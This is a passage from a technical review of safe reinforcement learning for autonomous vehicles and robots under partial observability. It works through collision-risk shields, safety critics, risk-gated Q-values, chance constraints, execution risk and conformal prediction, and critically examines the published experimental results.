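With many road users, there are far too many joint states to compute in advance. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues therefore pair every car with every pedestrian and treat each pair, plus one obstacle, as a separate small scene. They also add an unseen car and an unseen pedestrian, so that the agent always allows for a road user coming out of a hidden area. For each action, the system takes the lowest success probability and the lowest Q-value across all scenes.

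The researchers warn that taking the minimum Q-value could be too conservative in crowds. For the success probability, I think the more serious error is that the minimum can underestimate the risk. The chance of avoiding everyone is at most the chance of avoiding the most dangerous pair, and can be much lower. Suppose an action has an independent 0.8 per cent collision risk in each of five scenes. The minimum rule gives a risk of 0.8 per cent, which passes a 1 per cent limit, but the combined risk is 1 − 0.992^5 = 3.9 per cent.

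The risk estimate for each scene also assumes that the car will then do whatever is safest in that scene. If the car must brake in one scene to avoid a pedestrian and accelerate in another to avoid a car behind it, both scenes can look safe even though no single action works for both.

The number of scenes grows in proportion to the number of cars or pedestrians. With one pedestrian and more than seven cars, choosing an action took longer than the 0.1 seconds between decisions. The researchers note that the system could run the calculations in parallel or decide less often.

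### No collisions in 10,000 simulations

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues tested their system in five scenarios at a T-junction: sensor noise, a blocked view, a car interacting with a pedestrian, a car that should yield to the agent, and a stream of cars and pedestrians with both noise and obstacles. In the noisy scenarios, the sensors had false negative and false positive rates of 10 per cent each.

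The complete system had no collisions in 10,000 simulations. A hand-written rule restricted by the same success probabilities also had none, so the result again doesn't depend on Q-learning. Q-learning did make crossing faster. In the busiest scenario, the unrestricted Q-network crossed about twice as fast as the rules, and the restricted Q-network took a similar time but was much safer.

No collisions in 10,000 runs doesn't prove that the risk is zero. If the collision risk per run is q, the probability of seeing no collision in 10,000 independent runs is (1 − q)^10,000. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

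q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) = 0.0003.

The runs are therefore compatible with a collision risk of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a car that made 20 such crossings a day would collide about twice a year. The paper doesn't make clear whether each of the five scenarios had 10,000 runs. If the 10,000 runs were split equally among them, the upper limit for any one scenario would be about 15 in 10,000.

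The earlier tests have the same limitation. Even if the true risk were 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 runs would contain no collision 37 per cent of the time. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below that level would take about 30,000 runs without a collision.

More runs would narrow this range only for the same simulator. The success probabilities are based on how the other cars behave in that simulator, and all five networks were trained on the same simulated traffic. If a real driver behaved differently, all of these estimates could be wrong at once.

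### Why the guarantee weakens when cars are hidden

The success probabilities are calculated as if the agent will see every road user at every later step. The paper gives no formula for combining them over a belief, but it uses QMDP to combine the Q-values. If the system averaged the success probabilities in the same way, its estimate for going would be correct, at 1 − p, because nothing the agent sees afterwards can change the outcome.

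Creeping would get the wrong value, as it did under QMDP. A car that could see the state after creeping would always have a safe move, so P_S for creeping is 1 in both states and averages 1 for any p. The rule therefore counts creeping as risk-free. But if the car still can't see the state and p = 0.1, its success probability after creeping is only 0.9, and at the next step the fallback is to go, with a 10 per cent risk of collision.

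Taking the minimum over all possible states or over the five networks' predictions would not help, because every entry for creeping is 1. A perfect belief would not help either, because the error is in the table.

The experiments don't show how often this matters. In the tests by Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, hard braking was always safe, so a car without an allowed action could stop. If braking was usually safe in the later scenarios too, those scenarios would seldom have exposed the error. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues left partial observability to future work. The results from Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues support extending the method to partial observability in practice, but don't prove the guarantee for hidden states.

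Restoring the guarantee requires computing success probabilities for beliefs. Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, approximate the highest probability of meeting a requirement from a belief, with bounds on the resulting policy. Their methods compute values at selected beliefs instead of all of them. At p = 0.1, the exact calculation gives creeping a success probability of 0.9, so the agent can rule out creeping while it still has the option to yield. Using beliefs takes more computation than using a table of visible states, and it still requires correct transition and observation probabilities.

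If the designer has to estimate the probabilities from data, the risk limit can also account for estimation error. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a set of models that contains the true one with a chosen confidence, then allows only actions whose risk stays within the limit in the worst of them. With 95 per cent confidence and a 1 per cent limit, the shield has at most a 5 per cent chance of allowing an action whose risk is above 1 per cent. The guarantee applies to fully observed problems.

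### Learning the risk from collisions

An agent without a model can learn the risk much as it learns a Q-value. It moves its estimate, often called a safety critic, towards 1 if the action immediately causes a collision, and otherwise towards the estimated risk of the next action.

*Learning to be Safe* (2020) uses a safety critic to mask risky actions and proves a limit on the discounted probability of failure, if safe actions exist. Discounting makes later failures count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen in 50 steps counts as a risk of only 0.5 per cent.

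The proof also assumes an accurate critic, but a learned risk estimate has the same weaknesses as a learned Q-value. If the agent trained at quiet junctions and learned that going carries a 0.5 per cent risk, a 1 per cent limit would allow it to go at a busy junction where the true risk is 10 per cent.

Random error in the estimates also lets risky actions pass the limit. If the car in the four-speed example has a true collision risk of 4 per cent at every speed and has tried each speed 25 times, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one speed has had no collisions and therefore has an estimated risk of zero. A 1 per cent limit should rule out all four speeds, but it usually allows at least one.

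*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. A simpler illustration is to start every speed's record with one imaginary collision. A speed would then need at least 99 safe tries before its estimated risk fell to 1 per cent. Overestimating risk reduces accidental approvals of unsafe actions but bans more safe ones, and the agent may have to use the fallback more often. Without assumptions about the environment, the paper aims only to reduce the probability of failure, not to guarantee safety.

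*ProSh* (2025), a newer shielding method with formal safety guarantees, also depends on the accuracy of its learned critic. Its theory focuses on deterministic environments.

### How soon will a collision happen?

*Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning* (Steinecker, Luettel and Maehlisch, 2024) describes CollisionPro, a network that estimates the probability of a collision within 0.1 seconds, 0.2 seconds and so on up to 2 seconds. The network learns the 0.1-second estimate directly from whether a collision follows. It can learn a longer estimate from the next moment's estimate for the remaining time. For example, the risk over 2 seconds is the chance of a collision in the first 0.1 seconds plus the chance of getting through that step and colliding in the next 1.9.

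The researchers trained it in a driving simulator with 30 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Many of the drivers broke traffic rules, and the 2,000 training episodes contained 744 collisions. The researchers drew samples related to collisions ten times as often as other samples but gave each a tenth of the weight, so that the oversampling wouldn't inflate the probabilities.

The table shows the share of 50 unseen collisions for which the 2-second estimate passed a given threshold.

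| Time before the collision | Threshold 1.25% | Threshold 5% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 s | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.8 to 1.2 s | 98% | 88% | 72% |
| 1.6 to 2.0 s | 88% | 66% | 38% |

A low estimate before a collision isn't necessarily wrong, since an event with a 1 per cent probability sometimes happens. Steinecker and colleagues also argue that false alarms have no clear meaning for probabilities. But a designer using a risk limit needs to know how often it would stop the car unnecessarily, which a table of collisions can't show. The average error over unseen episodes approached zero, but underestimates in dangerous situations and overestimates in safe ones can cancel out in such an average.

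CollisionPro estimates the risk of one fixed driving policy, not of each action, so it can warn a driver but can't yet supply the estimates in step 1 of the rule. Steinecker and colleagues leave estimates for individual actions to future work. If the agent starts braking in response to the warnings, its policy changes, and the probabilities estimated for the old policy no longer apply.

### Risk-gated Q-values

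*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses learned risk both to limit the agent's actions and to score the remaining ones. The agent summarises a window of recent observations and actions as o, rather than keeping a belief, and uses o to predict ρ(o, a), the risk that action a will soon cause a safety violation.

The agent also has several networks, called critics, that each estimate the Q-value. Let Q⁺ be the highest of their estimates and Q⁻ the lowest. The score of an action is

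Q_gate(o, a) = (1 − ρ(o, a)) Q⁺(o, a) + ρ(o, a) Q⁻(o, a).

An action's score is the most optimistic estimate when its risk is 0 and the most pessimistic when its risk is 1. The agent takes the highest-scoring action within a risk limit, or the action with the lowest predicted risk if no action is within the limit. During training, it also subtracts a multiple of the predicted risk from the reward.

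The drawback is that one wrong risk estimate can affect both the limit check and the score. Suppose the critics' estimates range from −20 to 10 for going and from 8.5 to 9 for looking. If p = 0.04 and the agent estimates the risk correctly, going scores 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × (−20) = 8.8. Looking has no risk and scores 9, so the car looks. If the agent instead estimates the risk of going at 0.005, going scores 9.85 and passes a 1 per cent limit, so the car goes despite a 4 per cent collision risk.

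Even when the estimated risk is correctly low, the score is too high, because using the highest of the critics' estimates brings back maximisation bias. If five critics have independent, normally distributed errors around the true value, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 standard deviations above it. Going at p = 0.04 has a score of 8.8 but a true value of 5.60.

The theory assumes that the critics' errors are independent and can go in either direction, so the target value probably lies between Q⁻ and Q⁺. With five critics that are equally likely to be too high or too low, the target falls outside this range about 6 per cent of the time. If each critic has a 90 per cent chance of being too high, all five are too high 59 per cent of the time. Critics trained on the same quiet junctions could easily share a bias like this.

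Liu and colleagues say that their analysis confirms safety guarantees, but its main bound limits the error in the values, not the probability of a violation. The theory also assumes that, with enough data, the risk predicted from a short window approaches the true risk given the whole history. This assumption is false at the junction if the decisive clue, such as an engine heard earlier, is no longer in the window.

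Like a one-step shield, a predictor that looks only one step ahead misses the danger of creeping. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) estimate whether a whole option (a course of several actions) will finish safely. At p = 0.1, a correct estimate for "creep, then go" would include the 10 per cent collision risk. In their navigation tests, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checked single steps, and task performance was about the same.

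### Results in glucose control and navigation

Liu and colleagues tested risk gating on insulin dosing in ten simulated patients with diabetes. The controller received glucose readings but no information about meals, and insulin takes time to act. The controller chose a dose every 3 minutes, trained for a month and then ran for 14 days. The table gives the average percentage of time that glucose was in range, below 70 mg/dL, and above 180 mg/dL, first for adults and then for adolescents.

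| Controller | In range | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID, a classical feedback controller | 80.4 / 66.6 | 9.7 / 20.3 | 10.0 / 13.1 |
| PPO, no safety constraint | 77.3 / 65.7 | 2.2 / 13.8 | 20.5 / 20.5 |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0 / 66.3 | 1.9 / 13.3 | 22.1 / 20.4 |
| Planner with a belief | 74.4 / 56.9 | 11.6 / 10.0 | 14.0 / 33.1 |
| Risk-gated | 82.0 / 71.6 | 4.2 / 11.2 | 13.8 / 17.2 |

The risk-gated controller kept glucose in range the longest in both groups, but its lead over PID in adults was only 1.6 points, with standard deviations of 12.0 and 18.8 points. It took 4.4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 61.9 for the planner that uses a belief. However, adults spent almost twice as long with low glucose under risk gating as under ordinary PPO, and low glucose is the safety violation in the theory.

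Predicted risk has a correlation of 0.998 with the risk computed later. Liu and colleagues compute both with the same formula, using the predicted glucose response for the first and the actual response for the second. The correlation therefore shows that the predictor forecasts the next glucose response well, but it doesn't show whether the formula is a good measure of danger to the patient.

The navigation tests used simulated robots that earn rewards for a task and incur costs for unsafe behaviour.

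| Agent | Goal task: reward / cost | Circle task: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety constraint | 11.4 / 110 | 25.2 / 278 |
| CPO, with a cost constraint | −0.1 / 26 | 4.2 / 61 |
| PCPO, a variant of CPO | −0.7 / 6 | 3.1 / 52 |
| Planner with a belief | −0.7 / 102 | 9.5 / 237 |
| Risk-gated | 5.4 / 37 | 10.9 / 106 |

Compared with PPO, risk gating cut the cost by more than 60 per cent and kept over 40 per cent of the reward. That is a reasonable compromise, but the costs are still high. The paper divides costs by 25, the usual cost limit in these benchmarks, and the risk-gated agent exceeded that limit by about half on the first task and more than fourfold on the second.

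Liu and colleagues emphasise the ratio of reward to cost, on which their method ranks first. PPO, which has no safety constraint, ranks second on both tasks, ahead of every baseline that has one, so this ratio is a poor measure of safety. The RCPO and TRPO-Lag baselines have identical results in every column, which suggests a copying error or a duplicated run.

### When disagreement is mistaken for danger

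Some methods train several models to predict what will happen next, treat disagreement between them as a sign of risk, and penalise plans on which their predictions differ. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot had a distance sensor but did not directly observe how the obstacles were moving.

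The robot's planner considered 50 sequences of ten actions each and picked the one with the lowest predicted sum of remaining distance to the goal and λ times a measure of risk. This penalizes risk rather than limiting it, but it tests whether the measure identifies dangerous actions. Each collision rate comes from 200 episodes.

| Measure of risk | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% |
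| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Penalising disagreement made collisions more frequent. According to Wang, this happened because the models disagreed most in open areas with little training data and agreed about moving obstacles already observed. Near those obstacles, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to them was slightly negative (−0.06). Similarly, a car approaching at a steady speed is easy to predict but dangerous to pull out in front of.

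The evidence that the penalty does harm is weaker than the evidence that the collision predictor helps. With the penalty, the collision rate rose from 26 to 34 per cent, which is 16 extra collisions in 200 episodes. Treating the two sets of episodes as independent, I get a p-value of about 0.08. The episodes were paired, so a paired test might give a clearer result, but Wang reports one only for the comparison between disagreement and the predictor. With the predictor, the rate fell from 26 to 14 per cent, and the same rough method gives a p-value of about 0.002. Wang calls this an order-of-magnitude fall, but the rate fell by slightly less than half.

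The baseline is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. An earlier comparison used the same planner with four kinds of model and no risk penalty, and found collision rates of 12, 14, 18 and 38 per cent. None of these matches the baseline's 26 per cent, and neither does their average of 20.5 per cent. Even without a risk penalty, the best of those models gave a lower collision rate than the learned predictor.

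The predictor separates collisions from safe steps almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97 where chance would give 0.5. Yet its listed inputs are the robot's own position, heading, speeds and action, and do not include the positions of the obstacles, which change at random every episode. Either the description omits an input or the test was easier than it appears.

This is a workshop paper by a single author, and the comparison of risk measures comes from one navigation task. A second task, balancing a pendulum, involves no collisions. The results are a good reason not to assume that disagreement measures danger, but they don't show that penalising it generally makes agents less safe.

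The best measure in the table, distance to the nearest obstacle, would not help the car behind the lorry, because a distance sensor measures the gap to the lorry and detects nothing beyond it. A learned predictor could in principle associate a blocked view with later collisions if its inputs include the view and its training data includes enough such collisions.

Disagreement may still be a useful sign that a risk estimate is unreliable. Suppose five collision predictors estimate the risk of going at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.5 per cent. Their average, 0.64 per cent, is below a 1 per cent limit, but an agent that uses the highest estimate would look or yield. Using the highest estimate makes the agent more careful when the predictors disagree about the collision itself, but it doesn't help if all five trained only at quiet junctions and share the same error.

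## Bounding collision risk over a whole trajectory

At p = 0.005, driving out has a collision risk of 0.5 per cent, which is within a 1 per cent limit on a single action. But if the car makes 100 such crossings and their risks are independent, it gets through all of them with probability 0.995^100 = 0.61, so the chance of at least one collision is 39 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the risk per crossing would have to be about 0.01 per cent, a fiftieth of the original 0.5 per cent.

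A chance constraint limits the total risk instead. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, define a chance-constrained POMDP as an ordinary POMDP with a set F of failures and a limit Δ. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

Pr( (s_t, a_t) is in F at some step t | b_0 ) ≤ Δ,

where b_0 is the belief at the start. The reward usually no longer includes a collision penalty, because the limit takes its place. Moss and colleagues count this as an advantage, since industries such as aviation already set target failure probabilities and the designer doesn't have to find a penalty that happens to produce the right one.

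Without the penalty, the agent depends entirely on the limit. At the junction, going would earn a reward of 10 if the road is clear and 0 after a collision, while yielding would still earn 4. An agent that couldn't look would go at any collision probability p below 60 per cent unless the limit prevented it.

### What the limit covers

A designer can apply a 1 per cent limit on collision risk to each step, to the whole trip as estimated at the start, or to the rest of the trip as estimated from every belief the agent might reach.

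| Behaviour | Each step | Whole trip, judged at the start | Rest of the trip, judged from every belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crossing at p = 0.5% | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 50 steps with a risk of 0.1% each | allowed | banned | banned |
| Going at p = 50%, which comes up on one trip in 100 | banned | allowed | banned |

In the last row, the car has a clear view on 99 trips out of 100 and meets a parked lorry on the other. The risk at the start of the trip is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5 per cent, so a limit checked only then allows the car to drive out from behind the lorry with a 50 per cent chance of a collision. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) notes that some earlier work imposed the limit only at the start. Checking it from every later belief prevents this.

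The stricter check can also ban actions with very little total risk. Suppose an action has a one-in-1,000 chance of taking the car to a spot where even the safest move has a 10 per cent risk of collision. The total risk is 0.01 per cent, but the agent must avoid the action because it could lead to a belief from which no policy meets the limit.

Even when the collision risk of each whole trip is limited, the risk accumulates over many trips. A car with a 1 per cent risk of collision per trip is more likely than not to have had a collision after 69 independent trips.

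### Adding up the risk of each step

The simplest way to bound the total is to add the risks of the individual steps. Let X be the number of steps at which a collision occurs. X is at least 1 whenever there is any collision and 0 otherwise, so the probability of a collision is at most the expected value of X. That expected value is the sum of the step risks r_t:

Pr(at least one collision) ≤ r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T.

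This is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. For 50 steps at 0.1 per cent each, it gives 5 per cent. If the steps are independent, the exact probability is 1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9 per cent, so the bound is close. It becomes looser as the total grows. For 100 crossings at 0.5 per cent each, it gives 50 per cent instead of 39, and for 300 it gives 150 per cent, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

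The union bound needs no assumption about how the risks are related, but the product formula does. Suppose the car has to cross two lanes with a 5 per cent risk in each.

| Source of the danger | True risk | Union bound | Product formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice across both lanes, which would cause a crash in either | 5% | 10% | 9.75% |
| A separate hidden car in each lane, independent of the other | 9.75% | 10% | 9.75% |
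| One hidden car, in the near lane or the far lane but never both | 10% | 10% | 9.75% |

With ice, the union bound is twice the true risk because it counts the same danger in both lanes. If one shared cause accounted for the entire 0.1 per cent risk at each of 50 steps, the true total would be 0.1 per cent and the bound would be 50 times that. With a single hidden car, the bound is exact and the product formula is slightly too low. A designer who doesn't know how the risks are related can therefore rely on the union bound, but not on the product formula.

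### Spending a risk budget

The union bound lets an agent treat its limit as a budget and divide it among its steps as it likes, as long as the steps' risks add up to no more than the limit. Suppose a car with a 1 per cent budget passes five junctions where it can't look, and p is 0.5 per cent at one of them and 0.05 per cent at the others. If the car allots 0.2 per cent to each junction, it has to yield at the riskiest one. An uneven split lets it go at all five, because the risks add up to 0.7 per cent.

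A Q-learning agent can keep collision risk over a whole trajectory within a limit only if its input includes the remaining risk budget. At p = 0.005, going is within the limit if the remaining budget is 0.7 per cent but exceeds it if the remaining budget is 0.3 per cent, even though the agent's belief about the road is the same in both cases.

Many planners look N steps ahead, take one step and then plan again, which can push the total risk over its limit even if every plan stays within its own allowance. If the risk over T steps must stay below α, a proportional allowance for each plan is αN/T. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows that the total risk can then reach αN. For example, with a 1 per cent limit over 100 steps and ten-step plans, each plan is allowed a risk of 0.1 per cent. All of that risk can fall in the first step, which the car takes before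 it discards the rest of the plan and starts again with a new allowance. After 100 steps, the total risk may reach 10 per cent.

Their remedy is to keep a running balance:

1. The balance starts at ρ_0 and grows by δ after every step.
2. The car looks for a plan whose risk fits within the balance, including the risk of an emergency stop along the way.
3. It takes the first step of the plan and subtracts the risk of that step and of a stop straight afterwards.
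4. If no plan fits, it brakes.

The probability of a collision by step T is then at most ρ_0 + δT. A designer can set δ to zero to limit the risk of one task, or ρ_0 to zero to limit the risk per million steps. With ρ_0 = 0, unused risk accumulates. If δ is 0.001 per cent, a car that has waited 1,000 steps behind the lorry may take a 1 per cent risk of collision in one crossing.

Huang and colleagues also have to predict the car's future beliefs. A planner that assumes the car will receive no further observations overestimates the risk. They make this cautious assumption for the next step and for emergency stops, and use a more optimistic forecast for the rest of the plan. The guarantee still holds because the car subtracts only the cautious estimate for the step it takes.

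In two simulated driving experiments, they found their method safer and less cautious than the alternatives. However, they count a stationary vehicle as safe even if another vehicle hits it. A car that crept out from behind the lorry and stopped in the road would therefore meet the guarantee.

### Execution risk

Adding up step risks ignores what the agent learns by surviving. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived a more exact measure called execution risk, the probability of failure from a given belief onwards. Let r(b) be the probability that the current state is a collision. In a form close to the one Zhitnikov and Indelman give, the execution risk of a policy is

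er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) Σ_z Pr(z | b_safe, a) er(b_z).

Here a is the action the policy chooses at b. The belief b_safe is b with all collision states removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The filter computes b_z from b_safe, the action a and the observation z.

Suppose a lorry hides at most one car, which is in the near lane with probability 0.02 and in the far lane with probability 0.03. The agent's car crosses the near lane, listens at a traffic island for an engine, and crosses the far lane only if the sensor registers nothing. As before, the sensor misses 12 per cent of approaching cars.

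1. The collision risk in the near lane is 0.02.
2. If the car gets through, the near lane must have been clear. The probability of a car in the far lane rises to 0.03 / 0.98 = 0.0306.
3. The car collides in the far lane only if there is a car and the sensor misses it, which has a probability of 0.0306 × 0.12 = 0.00367.
4. The execution risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00367 = 0.0236.

Without the correction in step 2, the agent would use 0.03 and slightly underestimate the risk. In the ice example, it would overestimate the risk, and by more. If a car crosses the near lane without skidding, there is no ice, so its remaining risk is zero and its total risk is 5 per cent. If the filter carried the 5 per cent chance of ice forward unchanged, the total would be 9.75 per cent. The belief has to be conditioned on survival because the first term already counts every trajectory that ended in a collision.

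The RAO\* algorithm uses execution risk to search for the best policy within the risk limit. It searches forward from the current belief, using optimistic estimates of reward and risk for the parts it has not yet explored. It discards any branch that exceeds the limit even under the optimistic risk estimate.

For example, suppose the agent starts at p = 0.04 with a 1 per cent limit on risk for the whole trip, and plans to go after a silent sensor reading. The sensor is silent with probability 0.96, and going then has a 0.5 per cent risk, so this part of the plan uses 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.48 percentage points of the limit and leaves 0.52. An alarm has probability 0.04, so the risk after an alarm can be at most 0.52 / 0.04 = 13 per cent. Going after an alarm has an 88 per cent risk, so the search can discard that option.

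Zhitnikov and Indelman object that an action can pass this test and still break the limit, so the planner has to check every remaining action again. Stopping the search early is more dangerous. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) describes a case where RAO\* stops before exploring one state and counts the risk from that state as zero. It can then accept a policy with a 75 per cent risk of failure when the limit is 67 per cent. A planner that may run out of time needs to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it.

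The search can also be slow. According to *Vulcan* (2018), RAO\* solves very large problems quickly if it has good estimates to guide it, but in the worst case it has to go through every possible policy. *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* reduces the computation needed while driving by preparing a library of manoeuvres in advance. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) points out that the standard model also cannot represent how long an action takes, which is a limitation for driving.

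### Limits on expected cost

A constrained POMDP limits the expected total cost of unsafe events instead of the probability of failure. Zaccaria and colleagues use this kind of limit for agents with a finite window. The two limits are the same if the first collision has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and there is no discounting. Otherwise, they can allow very different behaviour.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for touching the kerb and 100 for a collision. One car touches the kerb on every trip and never collides. Another has 99 perfect trips and then a collision. Both have an average penalty of 1 per trip, so both satisfy a limit of 1. If a chance constraint allows collisions on at most 0.5 per cent of trips, the first car satisfies it, but the second violates it because it collides on 1 per cent of trips.

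A cost limit gives some protection against collisions. If every collision has a cost of at least 100, an expected cost of 1 implies a collision risk of at most 1 per cent. But the designer then has to choose the costs as carefully as a collision penalty, and a few minor costs can reach the limit without making anyone less safe. A chance constraint treats every failure as equally bad, so if F includes both a scratched bumper and a fatal crash, the constraint gives the agent no reason to prefer the scratch.

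### Learning the failure probability

Calculating execution risk exactly is too slow for large problems, so ConstrainedZero, an algorithm by Moss and colleagues, estimates it with a neural network. The network takes the mean and spread of the belief as input and outputs the expected future reward, a probability for each action, and the probability of a future failure. Moss and colleagues train the network on simulated runs. At each step of a run, the training target for the failure probability is whether a failure occurred from that step on.

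The agent doesn't act on these outputs directly. It uses them in a tree search, which simulates possible futures from the current belief:

1. At each belief, it picks an action with a high estimated value or few earlier visits, provided that the action's estimated risk is within a threshold.
2. It simulates the action and an observation, and updates the belief.
3. When it reaches a new belief, it uses the network's estimates of value and failure probability.
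4. It passes both estimates back up the tree. If p is the immediate risk and p′ the later risk, the total is p + (1 − p)p′, and each action's estimate is the average over its simulations.
5. It adjusts the threshold.

Moss and colleagues derive the formula in step 4 by assuming that immediate and later failures are independent. The formula is exact without that assumption if p′ is the risk of later failure given no immediate failure. But their belief update uses only actions and observations, so a case like ice could still cause an error. They also allow a discount on p′, which lowers the estimate of later risk.

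The threshold in step 5 starts at the target Δ_0. If an action's estimated risk is above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ_0). Otherwise it falls by ηΔ_0, where η is a small step size. With a target of 1 per cent, one increase cancels 99 decreases. The algorithm also keeps the threshold at or above the lowest estimated risk among the actions it has tried. If that lowest risk is 3 per cent, a threshold below 3 per cent rises straight to it, so that the agent always has at least one action available.

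This technique comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method with a guarantee about long-run error rates. An "error" here is an action in the search whose estimated risk is above the threshold. Increases and decreases in the threshold balance when about 1 per cent of the actions are errors, which is different from the agent colliding in 1 per cent of runs. The agent also uses the higher of the target and the adapted threshold, so adaptation can only loosen the limit. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the result may deviate from the target when the estimates are approximate.

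The algorithm was tested on three tasks. In the first, an agent on a line had to stop close to a target point, but could see its position clearly only near a light some distance away. In the second, an aircraft climbed or descended to avoid another. In the third, the agent injected carbon dioxide underground and had to prevent leaks. The table shows the percentage of 100 runs that ended in failure.

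| Agent | Stopping at a point (limit 1%) | Aircraft (limit 1%) | Carbon storage (limit 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Trained with a fixed threshold | 66 | 3 | 69 |
| Search without the network | 1 | 32 | 100 |
| Action probabilities only, no search | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Lowest predicted failure, one step ahead | 80 | 0 | 0 |

ConstrainedZero's failure rates match the limits, but 100 runs are too few to confirm that they do. At 95 per cent confidence, the results are compatible with failure rates of up to 4.7, 3.0 and 10.2 per cent.

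A fixed threshold led to many more failures even though it is never looser than the adapted one, probably because the search multiplies an action's score by zero if its risk is over the threshold. If every action is over, they all score zero and the agent has no basis for choosing the safest. Some of the benefit of adaptation may therefore come from having a sensible fallback in that case.

The last row shows that the failure estimates are not reliable on their own. In the first task, an agent that always took the action with the lowest predicted failure probability failed in 80 per cent of runs. The network also receives only the mean and spread of the belief, so it cannot distinguish beliefs that share these values but call for different actions.

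### Conformal prediction among pedestrians

Conformal prediction can also give the agent a safety margin around other road users. Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, extended their shielded planner to a robot that moves among pedestrians. At every step, the robot does the following:

1. A recurrent network predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next three steps.
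2. The robot looks at how wrong its last 30 predictions were and sets a radius intended to cover 95 per cent of future errors.
3. It treats every position inside that radius, plus a buffer of half a grid square, as unsafe.
4. It works out which belief supports are winning for the next three steps and bans actions that could leave them.
5. It plans with the remaining actions.

The radius is the ⌈31(1 − λ)⌉-th smallest of the last 30 errors. After a prediction inside the radius, λ rises by 0.00004. After a miss, it falls by 0.00076, which eventually widens the radius. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, λ is 0.0495 and the radius is the largest of the 30 errors, 0.736 squares. The robot would need about 375 accurate predictions in a row before it switched to the second largest, so the radius adapts slowly.

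The method makes no assumption about how pedestrians move. What it promises is an average over time. Over T steps, the average probability that a prediction error is inside the radius is at least

1 − δ − (λ_0 + α) / (αT),

where δ is the target error rate of 0.05, α is the learning rate of 0.0008, and λ_0 is the starting value of λ. If λ_0 is 0.05, the last term is 63.5/T. After 100 steps, the guaranteed average is only 31.5 per cent, and it takes 6,350 steps to come within one percentage point of 95.

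A robot can average 95 per cent safe steps in the long run without completing a single safe run. This happens if, for example, every run has 100 steps and the robot comes too close to someone on five of them. If violations are independent and occur on 5 per cent of steps, the chance of at least one in 20 steps is 64 per cent.

Sheng and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds with recorded movements of real pedestrians. The table gives the percentage of time the robot kept a safe distance in the most crowded version of each scene, averaged over 100 runs. The target was 95 per cent.

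| Scene | Pedestrians | No shield | Shield without the radius | Shield with the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 65 | 87.2 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Hotel | 55 | 92.1 | 95.7 | 98.2 |
| GC | 200 | 89.5 | 93.1 | 95.1 |

The full method met the target in all nine scenes and crowd sizes tested, with unsafe time between 1.2 and 4.9 per cent. The shield without the radius met the target in four of the nine.

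The researchers do not report how many runs contained a violation, but their distance measurements suggest that most runs in the GC scene did. With 200 pedestrians, the robot's closest approach averaged 0.25 squares, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If these distances use the same units as the half-square buffer, the robot entered the buffer in at least about 70 of the 100 runs, even though it was at a safe distance 95.1 per cent of the time.

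The method also assumes that the robot sees where every pedestrian is. Only the robot's own position is uncertain, so the results don't cover a road user hidden behind a lorry. The pedestrians were recorded, so they didn't react to the robot as real ones would.

### Limits on each future belief

Execution risk averages over observations, so a very safe belief can compensate for a dangerous one. Zhitnikov and Indelman give an example with three equally likely observations, after which the agent is safe with probability 0.1, 1 and 1. The average is 0.7, which satisfies a chance constraint that requires 0.7, even though one belief is extremely unsafe.

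The proposed constraint has two levels. The inner level requires the probability of being safe to stay above a set value at every belief along a possible future. The outer level requires this to hold for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the futures that different observations could lead to. With a required safety probability of 0.7 and ε = 0, the agent in the example must choose another action.

The inner test can use CVaR instead of a probability to limit how far the robot strays into an unsafe area in the worst cases, which distinguishes a slight overlap with an obstacle from a deep one. The test also speeds up planning because the planner can stop as soon as the result is certain. If it samples 100 futures with ε = 0.05, it can accept an action once 95 have passed and reject it once six have failed. Zhitnikov and Indelman report that, in simulations, planning was much faster than with a chance-constrained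 baseline and collision performance was the same.

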